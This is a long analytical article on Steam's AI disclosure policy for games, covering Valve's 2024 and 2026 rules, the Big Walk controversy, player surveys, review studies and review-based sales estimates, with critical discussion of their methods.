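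Valve no longer asked developers to prove they had rights to the training data. Instead, developers promised that their game contained nothing infringing, which moved most of the legal risk from Valve to them. Valve also said it would show much of each disclosure on the store page so customers could see how a game used AI. Two researchers at the University of Melbourne, writing in Stuff, argue that AI disclosure in games has more to do with copyright than with openness towards players. They say the disclosures would help Valve pull games quickly if somebody won a copyright claim over AI material.

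Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026 to tell developers that efficiency gains from AI tools are "not the focus of this section", according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. The section covers content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, writing and translation. It also still covers the store page and marketing. The main change was to code, which Valve had listed in 2024 among the content developers had to declare. Valve's own instructions, the *Content Survey*, still listed "art/code/sound" in March 2026, but The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that the current version matches the form.

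### What a developer has to declare

For the mystery set in an inn, the two versions of the rule would work out roughly like this:

| Generated item | From January 2024 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept sketch that stays in the studio | Unclear | No |
| Concept sketch shown on the store page | Yes | Yes |
| Texture on the tavern wall | Yes | Yes |
| Store banner | Yes | Yes |
| Line of code | Yes | No |

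The first row was unclear because Valve asked about AI use "during development" without saying whether that included pictures the studio threw away. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* mentions a colleague's question about using a Photoshop tool to fill in part of a concept drawing that nobody outside the studio will see. The second row has become more important since November, when Valve began to allow concept art among a game's screenshots. A developer who uploads an AI-generated sketch there has to declare it, even if an artist repainted everything in the game.

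Valve doesn't say how much an artist has to change a generated picture before it no longer counts as generated. The form refers to content created "with the help of AI tools", so a generated picture of an innkeeper surely counts even if an artist repainted the hands. A portrait that an artist painted from scratch after looking at a generated one probably doesn't. A portrait traced from a generated one is somewhere in between, and two honest developers could answer differently.

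Some studios seem to disclose more than they have to. The *Tomb Raider* remake had an AI disclosure on Steam, although its developer, Crystal Dynamics, described the finished content as "human-crafted". *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that such a game shouldn't need one. A large company may prefer to be cautious, but small developers also have trouble with the rule. *On Steam AI disclosures* (2025), a blog post from the month before the revision, is by a developer whose main character is a robot. The developer wants players to know that no language model wrote the robot's lines, and finds Valve's policy less clear than it should be.

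Once Valve has approved a game, developers also have to contact Steam Support to correct a mistake in the survey. A studio that finds a forgotten AI-generated placeholder after launch therefore has to explain the mistake to Valve as well as to its players.

### Other shops and the law

Other stores usually tell buyers less about AI use than Steam does. In a comparison published in February 2026, Stuff found no clear AI disclosures on the Epic Games Store, GOG, the console shops or the mobile app stores. A headline quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Valve softens Steam AI disclosure* gives the position of the head of Epic's store as "We do not police how developers make their games".

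On itch.io, players can search for an "AI Generated" tag, but the site doesn't require a disclosure on game pages. Steam requires disclosure, but developers write it in a free text field, so players can't use it to filter their search results. Someone who wants to avoid generated art has to open each store page and scroll down.

Kickstarter, where many independent studios raise money before a game exists, has the broadest rule of these sites. According to *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in crowdfunding, creators have had to declare since August 2023 whether AI contributed to any part of a project, including visual design, code and prototypes. A studio could therefore have to declare a generated sketch on Kickstarter but later leave it out of its Steam disclosure. The difference makes some sense because people who pay for an unfinished game have little to judge except how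 its makers are working.

Few laws require labels on ordinary game art, so for most independent studios the store's rule matters much more than the law. In the United States, the rules that The Dispute Index lists concern political deepfakes, automated phone calls and intimate images. The European Union's AI Act requires people to disclose deepfakes, but a picture counts as one only if it resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic, which excludes a painting of an invented innkeeper. The Act also allows lighter disclosure for deepfakes in clearly fictional works. China has had broader labelling rules for generated images since September 2025, but they are aimed mainly at online services, and how they apply to art inside a finished game is less clear.

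### Why supporters want a label

Many buyers care how a product is made even when it makes no difference to the product. An egg from a caged hen may taste the same as any other, but some shoppers won't buy it. Similarly, a player who thinks AI companies took artists' work unfairly has a reason to avoid a generated portrait, however good it looks. The player can act on that reason only if the store or the developer tells them the portrait was generated.

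Several independent developers supported Steam's disclosure rule in GamesRadar+'s *Steam's required AI disclosure is the right move*, published in July 2026. The creator of *Erenshor*, who goes by Burgee, said that players have "a right to choose what they're supporting". Brandon Sheffield, who directed *Demonschool*, wished every platform would do the same. Mike Bithell, who made *Thomas Was Alone* without generative AI, called arguing for less-informed customers "a wild stance", according to The Dispute Index.

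*Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 88.4% of game industry workers supported disclosing AI use. Close to half disagreed with Valve's decision to limit disclosure to content that players see or hear, which Chen takes as a sign of pressure for a stricter rule.

That disagreement follows from the supporters' own argument. If players have a right to know how a game was made, that right would seem to cover the 75 innkeeper images a studio generated before its artist started painting. Under Valve's current rule, buyers learn about the pictures they are paying for but very little about how the studio works. The narrower rule is easier to apply, though, because Valve can at least look at the finished game, while nobody outside a studio can count its discarded sketches.

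### Tim Sweeney's objection

Tim Sweeney runs Epic Games, whose store competes with Steam. In November 2025 he wrote that AI labels "make no sense for game stores", because nearly all future production would involve AI. GamesRadar+'s *Opposing Steam's AI disclosures* quotes him as saying that labels do belong in art exhibitions, where visitors want to know who made a work, and in marketplaces for licensing digital content, where buyers need to know about the rights.

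By the summer of 2026 Tim Sweeney was more worried about harm to developers. Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* quotes him calling the AI label a "Scarlet Letter" that developers have to accept because they need Steam's audience. It also quotes him blaming a "hater community" for trying to kill the games that have the label. He called Valve's policy "really irresponsible".

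Sweeney's first argument has become weaker since he made it. Valve now exempts coding assistants and office tools, so even if every studio used AI, not every game would have a label. About half of new Steam games have one today, so it still distinguishes between new releases. His argument would be stronger if that share reached 95%.

A critic of Epic Games' CEO compared AI labels on games to the labels on liquor, which people find useful even though all liquor contains alcohol. Buckley quotes the comparison with approval in *CEO of Epic Games thinks generative AI disclosures "make no sense for game stores"*. But a liquor label also has to show how strong the drink is. On Steam, a game with one generated painting on a tavern wall has the same heading on its page as a game in which everything is generated, and the page shows the difference only if the developer describes it.

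The argument that disclosure does harm is more serious. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found that games with a disclosure attract more criticism of AI in their negative reviews. But if buyers turn a game down after reading its disclosure, they evidently consider the information relevant. Sweeney could reply that they are prejudiced and would have enjoyed the game. Some surely would have, but shops don't usually hide facts about a product because customers might give them too much weight. His objection is stronger when the label misleads people, for example when a buyer sees the heading and assumes that the whole game is AI-generated.

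### What developers write in their disclosures

Whether the label misleads people therefore depends on what developers write under it. In a study summarised by Bazzaz and Cooper, Zhang analysed 584 disclosures from games released in 2024. Zhang used software to group the disclosures by topic, then read a selection closely. The most common subjects were voices, visual assets, translation and help with development work. The disclosures ranged from a single vague phrase to a detailed explanation of the developer's choices, and Zhang concluded that there were large gaps in transparency. Since the 2026 revision, developers no longer have to disclose much of the help they get from AI with development work.

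In a comparison by fragwyz, the AI disclosures of 138 successful games, which had many reviews, differed from those of 400 failed games in more than length and mentions of images.

| Content of the disclosure | Successful games | Failed games |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions images | 57% | 72% |
| Mentions voices | 24% | 8% |
| Mentions translation | 18% | 6% |
| Plays down the use, with words such as "assist" | 59% | 41% |
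| Says that people checked or refined the results | 21% | 12% |
| Is a single line of ten words or fewer | 13% | 35% |

The 15-point gap for images is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but it doesn't show that generated images make games fail. A beginner with no budget is more likely to need generated art and less likely to sell many copies. A studio that can afford voice acting and several languages has more uses of AI to mention. The figures may also include denials. One disclosure that fragwyz quotes reads "We do NOT use AI-generated art", which a simple search for art-related words could count as a mention.

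The successful games' disclosures are longer, but not always more useful. "Generative AI may have been used", a phrase fragwyz attributes to large publishers, gives a buyer less information than "There are some AI generated paintings", from a game that failed. A good disclosure for the inn mystery could be almost as short: "All forty portraits come from an image generator. An artist repainted the faces. The backgrounds are from an asset pack."

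Valve could get more answers like that by replacing the text field with a few fixed questions, such as whether any of the shipped art is generated and, if so, whether it is a little or most of it. Players could then filter games by the answers. This would help developers who used only one generated painting, and make it harder for others to give vague answers such as "may have been used".

### Who checks

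Valve compares each developer's answers with the game and its store page before release. On 3 November 2026 it said that its reviewers check whether developers have properly disclosed their use of AI. But reviewers can only judge by looking, so they would notice an innkeeper with six fingers but miss a good AI-generated wooden texture. They are also short of time. *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* (Dent, 2026) describes a backlog caused by the large number of new games.

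It isn't clear what happens to a developer who leaves out a disclosure. The Melbourne researchers could not say, and Sheffield, who supports the rule, believes that many developers ignore it. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* calls the disclosures voluntary, which is close to true in practice, although the rule requires them. *Crime Scene Cleaner* gained its disclosure 20 months after release, according to fragwyz, who suspects that Valve made many developers of older games comply in early 2026. News of the revised form may also have led some of them to reread the rule.

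Some people say that the label puts honest developers at a disadvantage. If two developers use the same generator and only one admits it, only that one gets the label and the criticism. Either abolishing the label or enforcing it better would remove this disadvantage, but only better enforcement would keep buyers informed.

Some players help enforce disclosure. A Steam group called AI Check tracks games with generated assets and records whether the developers disclosed them. Such groups can catch undisclosed AI use that Valve missed, but they have no access to a studio's files and can make mistakes.

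### *Big Walk*

The most heated argument about disclosure in 2026 concerned *Big Walk*, a cooperative game with no generated art. Its developer, House House, is the Australian studio behind *Untitled Goose Game*. Around sunrise and sunset, the game ran 50% slower for about 20 seconds because its engine, Unity, was drawing shadows for objects far behind the player. House House read the engine's code and asked a Unity engineer, who concluded that the change they wanted wasn't possible. After a few dead ends, a chatbot suggested a fix. The developers altered it heavily, and the result was about ten lines of code.

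House House described its use of generative AI in its entry for the Independent Games Festival. It published a version of that description on 10 November, after the 19 jurors had announced their pledge. *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk*, by Demonxz95, reproduces the statement. The studio said that it had used generative AI only for a tiny part of the code, and that it had put no disclosure on Steam because Valve doesn't ask about code. It also apologised, called its lack of an internal AI policy a failure, and worried that even a disclosure like this one might help make the technology seem normal.

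Players responded with refunds and negative reviews, according to GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use*, though nobody has published the number of refunds. 失野 (2026), in *『Big Walk』デバッグへのAI使用公表でSteamに低評価相次ぐ。一方、批判は行き過ぎとの声*, counted 366 negative and 426 positive reviews on the day of the statement, so 54% recommended the game. The next day there were 130 negative and 652 positive reviews, or 83% positive. Some players posted positive reviews to protest the negative ones. By 12 November, GamesRadar+'s *Ex-Gears of War lead says Big Walk AI critics* reported that the reviews had recovered.

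Many of the unhappy reviewers had enjoyed the game. One wrote that customers should be able to decide whether to give money to a company that uses AI, and that House House should have told them before release. Others said they had lost trust in the studio. House House had followed Steam's rule, so these players were objecting to what Valve had chosen to leave out of it. Under the rule's 2024 wording, House House would probably have had to disclose the ten lines.

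Some reports made the affair sound worse than it was. Demonxz95 wrote that the festival had disqualified the game, but *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) found that the festival had announced no disqualification. House House could probably withstand a week of bad publicity because it was already well known and *Big Walk* was a hit, but a new developer with twenty reviews might not recover from ten angry ones. Developers who have used even one AI-generated icon could also conclude from the case that it is safer not to disclose it.

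### When players suspect human-made art

Weak enforcement also harms studios that have nothing to disclose. Players know that some developers hide their use of AI, so a missing disclosure doesn't prove that a person drew the art. The Melbourne researchers write that suspicion has led to wrongful accusations against human artists and to cancellations.

Abandoned Sheep, the maker of *Schrodinger's Cat Burglar*, commissioned a replacement for a promotional picture after people accused it of using AI, but the accusations continued. A small studio may have money for only one good piece of store art, so replacing it can use up a large part of the art budget.

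A studio can protect itself against false accusations of using AI by keeping the artist's sketches and layered files. Generated pictures are normally flat, so a layered file is good evidence that somebody painted the art, especially alongside dated sketches. It isn't proof, because someone determined to cheat could paint over a generated picture and split the result into layers. The files also help only with people who look at them, and shoppers scrolling through Steam won't.

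## What players say about generated art

Players who complain about generated art in a game may object to it on principle, think it looks bad, or feel that the studio misled them. A developer needs to know which, because the remedies differ. Better art would satisfy players who care about quality, and honest disclosure would satisfy those who mind being misled, but only human-made art would satisfy those who object on principle.

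### What surveys found

The best-known survey comes from Quantic Foundry (2025), a research company with a free online quiz about why people play games. Between October and December 2025, it invited people who had just seen their quiz results to answer extra questions, and 1,799 did. Of these, 85% had a negative attitude to generative AI in video games, and 63% chose the most negative answer. In 2024, 79% of the company's respondents were negative about blockchain-based games, which were already notorious.

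*The Numbers Are In* (Sarnowski, 2026) mistakenly reports that over 1.75 million people answered the questions about AI, which is the number who have taken the main quiz. The actual number, 1,799, is large enough, since a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of at most about 2.3 percentage points. But the sample wasn't random, because respondents chose to take part. They probably didn't know that AI would come up, so anger about it is unlikely to have drawn them in, but people who take a quiz about their taste in games are presumably keener on games than the average player.

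Respondents to Quantic Foundry's survey disliked generative AI most for artwork, music and dialogue. 83% were negative about its use for dialogue, while about half were negative about software that adjusts a game's difficulty. Quantic Foundry reports no result for code. Younger players were more negative than older ones, with 3% of those aged 13 to 17 having a positive attitude, compared with 22% of those aged 45 or over.

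Carless reports a much milder result in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* GameDiscoverCo surveyed about 3,800 Steam players in June and July 2026. It recruited them through giveaways and describes them as more committed than normal. According to Gamereactor, the main question was what they thought of buying games with "any kind of 'we used AI' disclosure".

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
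| Absolutely no problem | 23.4% |
| Fine with it | 19.6% |
| Neutral | 25.6% |
| Not super keen | 23.3% |
| Would not buy under any circumstance | 8.1% |

The headline of GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI* says that 43% are "totally fine" with AI. *68,6% пользователей Steam не против ИИ в играх*, from the Russian site PlayGround.ru, adds the neutral answers to that 43% and reports that 68.6% don't object.

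The two companies surveyed different people and asked different questions, which surely explains most of the drop from 85% negative to 31% in seven months. Someone can dislike the use of generative AI in games and still buy a good game with one generated painting in it. Both surveys measure opinion, and nobody checked whether the 8% who said they would refuse to buy followed through.

GameDiscoverCo didn't separate art from other uses of AI in its main question, but it also asked players to describe in their own words which uses they accept. In about half of the 2,100 usable answers, players accepted AI for some purposes and not others. They mentioned code most often as acceptable (about 239 times), followed by prototypes and placeholders (119). PlayGround.ru described graphics, voices and stories in its headline as the most disputed uses.

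Although code was the most accepted use, 56% wanted developers to disclose the use of coding assistants too. Many players evidently want to know even about uses they wouldn't object to. Only 17% believed that developers fully disclose AI-generated pictures and sound.

### Players in China

In *Who embraces AI in play?*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 771 players recruited through Chinese social media. The players, whose average age was 23, rated how acceptable they found eight uses of AI, not including code, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generated art had the lowest average, 3.21, compared with 3.72 for stories that AI develops during play and 3.82 for characters controlled by AI.

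Art therefore ranks low in China too, but its average was slightly above the midpoint of 3. Age can't explain why these players were milder than Quantic Foundry's, because young people were the most hostile group among Quantic Foundry's players. The wording might explain the difference, since people can accept something without having a positive attitude to it. Opinions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.30, so plenty of respondents must have chosen 1 or 2.

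*It depends on where AI is used* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller survey that asked Chinese players aged 17 to 34 to explain their views. The researchers kept 310 questionnaires. Of the answers about generated assets, 35.2% mentioned benefits to developers, such as lower costs. The most common objections were a lack of creativity and poor quality, at 15.3% each, followed by a lack of authenticity or emotion at 12.7%. Only 3.4% mentioned copyright.

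The question covered art, voice acting and text together, so some of these answers may be about robotic voices. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 categories, none of which covers being misled or artists losing work. Chinese players may still care about honesty, since the question didn't mention a studio hiding anything.

### What half a million Steam reviews show

Reviews reflect players' behaviour more closely than surveys do, because reviewers have obtained a real game and decided whether to recommend it. Bazzaz and Cooper, whose counts of games disclosing generative AI were too low, also collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. About a third were of games with AI disclosures, and the rest were of games tagged as procedurally generated. The table shows the recommendation rates.

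| Reviews of | Disclosed games | Procedurally generated games | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 68.4% | 86.3% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 78.9% | 86.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 50.1% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Unfinished games in Early Access | 77.8% | 85.8% | 8.0 |
| Full releases | 65.7% | 86.8% | 21.1 |

Free games account for about a third of the overall gap. The rates imply that about 36% of reviews of disclosed games were of free games, compared with 16% for procedural games. If the share were also 16% for disclosed games, the gap would shrink from 18 points to about 12.

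Players are harsher on free games than on paid ones. This may be because people who pay have usually looked at the store page first, and those who object to AI can leave without buying, while anyone can try a free game on a whim. Free games with generated art may also be worse.

The figure for free disclosed games, 50.1%, is the least reliable in the table. When Bazzaz and Cooper split the reviews by genre, disclosed games in Steam's "Free To Play" genre did slightly better than procedural ones, at 74.5% against 73.1%. The genre doesn't include every free game, but 74.5% is still hard to reconcile with 50.1%. A few poorly reviewed free games with thousands of reviews each could have pulled the lower figure down. Bazzaz and Cooper confirmed that the overall difference remains when each game counts once, but they don't report this check for free games alone.

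Only 4.7% of reviews of games that disclose AI use mention AI, and 49.5% of those recommend the game. The remaining reviews must have a recommendation rate of about 69.3%, so leaving out every review that mentions AI would close less than one point of the 17.9-point gap. Either many players marked a game down for its AI use without saying so, which is possible because many Steam reviews are only a few words long, or most of the gap has other causes.

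Even the 4.7% may be too high. When Bazzaz and Cooper picked reviews for closer reading, their search terms included plain "ai", which players have long used for computer-controlled enemies. If they counted mentions the same way, some of these reviewers were complaining about how enemies behaved.

### Why procedural games are a poor comparison

The two groups of games also got their labels differently. Players vote to apply the procedural tag, so a game gets it only if players notice its generated levels and think them worth mentioning. Developers must apply the AI disclosure themselves, even if hardly anyone plays the game. The procedural group therefore leaves out many games that failed, while the disclosed group still includes such games.

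Players often choose a procedural game because they want a new dungeon every time, but generated menu icons don't draw players to a game. An AI disclosure may also cover only voices or a translation, so the gap doesn't measure how players feel about generated art.

Bazzaz and Cooper acknowledge that the labels have different origins, but argue that players encounter these technologies on Steam through both. That is a good reason to use the labels to describe how players receive the two kinds of game, but it doesn't help explain why the reception differs. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for price, Early Access and playing time. In it, the odds that a reviewer recommends a disclosed game are 37% lower, which for a typical paid game would mean a recommendation rate of about 81% instead of 87%. The model leaves out the studio's budget and experience, so reviewers may partly be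 responding to beginners' clumsy games rather than to generated art.

A better comparison would use games without a disclosure from the same year, with similar prices, genres and team sizes.

### What reviewers complain about

Bazzaz and Cooper took the most upvoted review mentioning AI from each game that disclosed using it, then chose 600 of these reviews. They deliberately made 70% of the sample negative, because negative reviews tend to give more detail. The sample therefore shows what reasons players give but not how common each one is. They sorted the reasons into five themes.

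Players' main complaint is poor quality. Reviewers pointed to extra fingers, and to tattoos that changed from one panel to the next. Many were bothered less by the mistakes than by the fact that no one had corrected them. One reviewer, who didn't oppose AI as such, complained that "nobody touched up the AI generated art to make it make sense". Once players had found several generated assets, some also became suspicious of the parts that people had made.

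Reviewers in the second theme rejected AI on principle. One called a game close to perfect but would not recommend it because some of the set dressing was generated. Another wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." Some gave a negative review to a free game they had enjoyed, because they feared that accepting generated art there would encourage large publishers to use it.

A third group felt deceived. One reviewer found hands with three fingers in a game whose developer had disclosed using AI only for references and inspiration. Others checked archived store pages to see whether a developer had always been as open about AI as it claimed.

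The fourth theme is acceptance. A reviewer who hated "AI slop" made an exception for a developer who had used AI to enlarge the game's original artwork. Some players forgave generated art in Early Access games because they took it for a placeholder, which may help explain the smaller gap for those games. Others enjoyed games built around talking to an AI. In the fifth and smallest theme, players complained that developers had not used AI, mostly for translations and voices.

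Players do raise all three objections, and a single review can contain more than one. The people who sorted the reviews disagreed about whether "AI slop" with no further comment was a judgement of quality or a rejection on principle. An innkeeper drawn with six fingers can prompt all three objections, because he looks bad, shows that the studio used a generator, and may contradict the store page.

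### Do disclosed games attract more criticism of AI?

Wiesinger and colleagues used a more suitable comparison group, games in the same Steam categories that had no disclosure. They counted AI-related terms in negative reviews of games with at least 30 such reviews. The rate was 22.26% for disclosed games and 17.20% for the others.

After these filters, however, the study had 70 games with a disclosure and only 19 without one. To see how much the result depended on which games were included, the researchers drew random sets from these games 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference each time. The interval runs from −2.97 to +12.90 points. The data are therefore consistent with much more criticism of games with a disclosure, no difference, or slightly more criticism of games without one.

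The broad list of terms also includes "lazy", "soulless" and "copyright" as well as "AI-generated", so a complaint about lazy level design counts as criticism of AI. This probably explains much of the surprisingly high 17.20% among games that disclose no AI, though some of their developers may have used it secretly.

A second measure looks stronger. At least one of the terms appeared in 24.31% of negative reviews of disclosed games and 14.35% of negative reviews of the other games. But the paper gives no interval for this difference, and the measure relies on the same terms and the same 19 games.

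Wiesinger and colleagues say in their results that the five-point difference is not statistically significant, but in their conclusion they list the random redrawing among the tests that support a measurable difference between the groups. The study found a hint of a difference but was too small to confirm it or rule it out, so Sweeney and other critics of disclosure can't use it as proof that a label attracts criticism. Even a conclusive difference wouldn't prove that, because disclosed games contain more generated material for players to criticise, with or without a label.

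### What would separate the explanations

An experiment could do better by showing players the same art under different labels. A studio could prepare a short demo of the inn mystery with several sets of portraits, some painted and some generated, some good and some visibly flawed. Each player would get one set at random. The studio would tell some players that an artist painted the portraits and others that a generator made them, regardless of how they were made. It would tell a third group that the portraits were human-made, then say after an hour of play that they were generated. The three objections predict different results.

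| If players object to | Ratings should fall when |
|---|---|
| Generated art on principle | The label says AI, even if the portraits are good or an artist painted them |
| Bad art | The portraits have visible flaws, whatever the label says |
| Being misled | Players learn about the AI late, after the studio denied it |

No one seems to have published such an experiment with game art. The nearest study, Bazzaz and Cooper's *Playing the Imitation Game* (2026), tested level design. About 140 Americans each played six short levels from *Super Mario Bros.* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. Half the levels in the pool were generated, and the researchers had removed those with obvious faults. Players guessed whether each level was generated and were right 53% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

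The players nevertheless gave higher ratings to levels they believed were human-made. On a scale from 1 to 5, these levels scored 3.72 for fun, compared with 2.92 for levels they believed were generated. Who had really made the level had no clear effect.

This looks like prejudice against AI, but players may also have decided that a machine made a level because they disliked it. Bazzaz and Cooper didn't assign the beliefs, so they report an association, not cause and effect. Some players' explanations fit this second explanation. Several took frustration or boredom as a sign of AI, while others took an enemy placed right at the start as a human joke.

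*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found the same pattern with pictures. Of the people who loved the generated picture *Mother and Child*, 76% thought a human had made it, compared with 38% of everyone else. Liking a picture seems to make people credit it to a person, so surveys and reviews alone can't show that people's beliefs about who made a picture came before their opinions of it.

Experiments avoid this problem when researchers choose which pictures to label as AI-generated, and several have done this with pictures outside games. According to Bazzaz and Cooper's summary, people sometimes prefer generated art when they don't know its origin, but often rate art lower once told that it is AI-generated, even if it isn't. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) cites one of these studies, by Ragot, Martin and Cojean (2020), as evidence of a bias against art made by AI. Poor quality therefore can't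 be the only reason people rate generated art lower, at least for single pictures. It is harder to say how much a label matters in a game, because players also judge the story and puzzles.

The best evidence on how people react to being misled about AI use comes from other kinds of work. Bazzaz and Cooper's review study cites thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed using AI for a task were trusted less than people who didn't. People exposed by someone else lost even more trust. If players react the same way, a studio would lose some trust by admitting to generated portraits and more by being caught, and would avoid any loss only if nobody ever found out.

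Real cases are harder to interpret because several things change at once. The remake of *The Roottrees are Dead* had a better interface as well as new art. The complaints about *Big Walk* can't have been about how generated art looked, since the game had none and many of the unhappy reviewers had enjoyed it, but they could have been objecting to AI on principle or to learning about it late. A small studio could test these explanations with a free demo and a few hundred volunteers, provided it told all of them the truth afterwards.

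## Whether AI disclosure reduces sales

The typical Steam game with an AI disclosure sells less than the typical game without one, but the disclosure may not be the reason. Some buyers may avoid games with the label. Developers with little money or experience may also be more likely to use AI and, with or without a disclosure, less likely to sell many copies. Generated art may also make games worse. Valve doesn't publish sales figures, so analysts trying to separate these explanations have to rely on sales estimates.

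### How analysts turn reviews into sales

The usual estimate of a game's sales starts from the number of reviews on its Steam page, on the assumption that a fairly steady share of buyers write one. fragwyz multiplies the reviews by 30 to estimate copies sold, then multiplies by the price to estimate revenue. If the inn mystery costs $10 and has 100 reviews, this method gives an estimate of 3,000 copies sold and $30,000 in revenue.

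The developer keeps roughly half of that. The example in Impress' *Steam Revenue Calculator* subtracts 5% of the gross figure for returns, 15% for lower prices in poorer countries and 10% for discounts. Valve then takes 30% of the rest, which leaves 49%, or about $14,700 for the inn mystery. Impress sets its low and high estimates 50% below and above the middle one, so the true figure could be anywhere from $7,350 to $22,050.

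The number of sales per review has also changed a lot. Grey Alien Games' *Using Steam reviews to estimate sales* found a median of 77 in figures collected from independent developers in 2018. VG Insights describes a fall from about 90 to about 30 over seven or eight years, and says the ratio varies with a game's popularity and price. At 77 sales per review, the inn mystery would have sold 7,700 copies instead of 3,000.

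Gamalytic's *How to accurately estimate Steam game sales* (2023) tested the simple method of estimating sales from review counts on about 120 games with public sales figures, which had a median of about 35 sales per review. The estimated total for all the games was within 1% of the real one, but only 43% of the individual estimates were within 30% (measured against the larger of the estimate and the real figure), and 29% were more than double the real figure or less than half of it. Gamalytic sells a rival estimate that uses more data, so it benefits from showing that the simple method is poor, but it published a list of the games it tested.

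Errors like these mostly cancel out when analysts compare thousands of games, as long as people who buy games that disclose AI use are as likely to write reviews as other buyers. Nobody has checked whether they are. If anger about AI makes them more likely to write reviews, these games sell even less than estimated from their reviews.

### Game Oracle's comparison

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is by Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, who is head of product and data at Game Oracle, a company that supplies market data about Steam. The analysis appeared in December 2025, but most of the press coverage came in June 2026. Burton took 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% had a disclosure, and counted the reviews each received in its first month. Using only the first month makes it fair to compare a game from January with one from October. Notebookcheck's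 *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* gives the basic results:

| | Disclosed games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of reviews in the first month | 4 | 7 |
| Games with no reviews | 19.8% | 15.2% |
| Typical rating, games with at least 100 reviews | 84.6% | 88.3% |

Notebookcheck calls the 4 and the 7 averages, but they are surely medians, since a few hits would pull an average much higher.

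At 30 copies per review, the two numbers represent only about 120 and 210 copies. Gamalytic excluded games that sold fewer than 1,000 copies from its test, so we don't know how well the method works for the typical game in this comparison. At $10 a copy, 120 copies bring in $1,200 before Valve takes its share. That casts doubt on the idea that amateurs might make quick money with AI, which *A new study attempts to prove gamers aren't sold on AI* suggests in its summary of Hunt (2026).

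Burton then adjusted for publisher, developer experience, genre and release date, and found that games with an AI disclosure had 52.6% fewer reviews than games without one.

This gap is oddly larger than the 43% gap between the medians, 4 and 7. If disclosed games come mainly from beginners without publishers, adjusting for that should have made the gap smaller. The most likely reason is that the two figures describe different games. The median reflects the game in the middle, while the adjusted figure may depend more on games that sell well, where Burton found the largest differences.

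#### What the causal diagram assumes

Burton chose what to adjust for by drawing a causal diagram, in which each arrow stands for an assumption that one thing affects another. A developer's experience, for example, has arrows to both AI use and the number of reviews in the first month, because beginners may be more likely to use AI and may also sell fewer copies whether they use it or not. Anything that affects both can produce a gap in reviews between games made with and without AI, even if AI has no effect, so an analyst should compare games that are alike in that respect.

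The quality of the finished game is different because AI use can affect it, and quality in turn affects reviews. If generated portraits make the inn mystery look poorly made and buyers stay away, AI has reduced sales. Comparing only games of equal quality would remove that part of the effect. Burton was right not to control for quality, because the aim was to estimate the total effect of using AI.

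But a total effect can't show that buyers dislike the label. Burton uses disclosure alone to decide whether a game used AI, so the data can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of using AI. Even if the adjustment had worked perfectly, the 53% would combine sales lost to the label with sales lost because AI made the game worse. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* quotes the analysis as concluding that, for promising games, "the 'AI Stigma' is real", which is a stronger claim than the method supports.

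A missing disclosure also doesn't prove that a game contains no AI. Burton reasoned that few developers would risk breaking the rules of the shop that provides most of their income, but fragwyz found that some better-earning games added their disclosure only around January 2026, a month after the analysis came out. The games without a disclosure therefore probably included some successful ones that used AI, which would make the gap look bigger than it was.

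The analysis doesn't separate art from other uses of AI either, because Burton found the disclosures too messy to sort by content. About three in five disclosures mention images, so the 53% also covers many games that used AI only for voices, music or translations.

#### Whether strong studios lose most

According to Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals*, AI use is "catastrophic" for good studios, with sales 40% to 60% lower. Burton found that it makes no difference for low-quality games.

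Part of this contrast would appear even if buyers treated all studios alike, because a game that would have had 500 reviews can lose 250, while one that would have had two can lose at most two. A studio with fans may also have more to lose because some of them follow its news and feel let down, as *Big Walk*'s reviewers did.

But experienced studios that use generative AI may differ from experienced studios that don't. A studio that has released three games and is running out of money has a strong reason to generate its art, and it will probably also spend less on testing and advertising. The adjustment for experience would treat it as equal to a studio that has released three games and is doing well.

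Press reports made the finding sound more direct than it was. Hunt wrote of "serious declines" at established studios, but Burton compared different games and did not follow any studio's sales over time, so the analysis could not show a decline at any studio. Tech4Gamers concluded that the largest publishers suffer most, but Burton's analysis left out statistical outliers, which probably included some of the biggest hits.

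#### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Burton measured publishers and experience but could not properly measure budgets or marketing. Burton therefore estimated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole gap. According to the figures PC Gamer quotes, it would have to multiply the odds of AI use by 2.7 and reduce reviews by 22%.

Those numbers can't be right if taken literally. Suppose the hidden cause is having no marketing budget, and this reduces a game's reviews by 22%. Even if every game that disclosed AI use lacked a budget and every other game had one, these games would have only 22% fewer reviews, not 53%. Burton may have measured reviews on a different scale or meant the point at which chance could explain the result.

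A simple calculation helps show how large an effect a hidden cause could have. Suppose having no marketing budget cuts a game's reviews by three quarters, which is plausible in a store where a few games take nearly all the revenue.

| Disclosed games with no budget | Other games with no budget | Gap this would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 23% |
| 80% | 20% | 53% |

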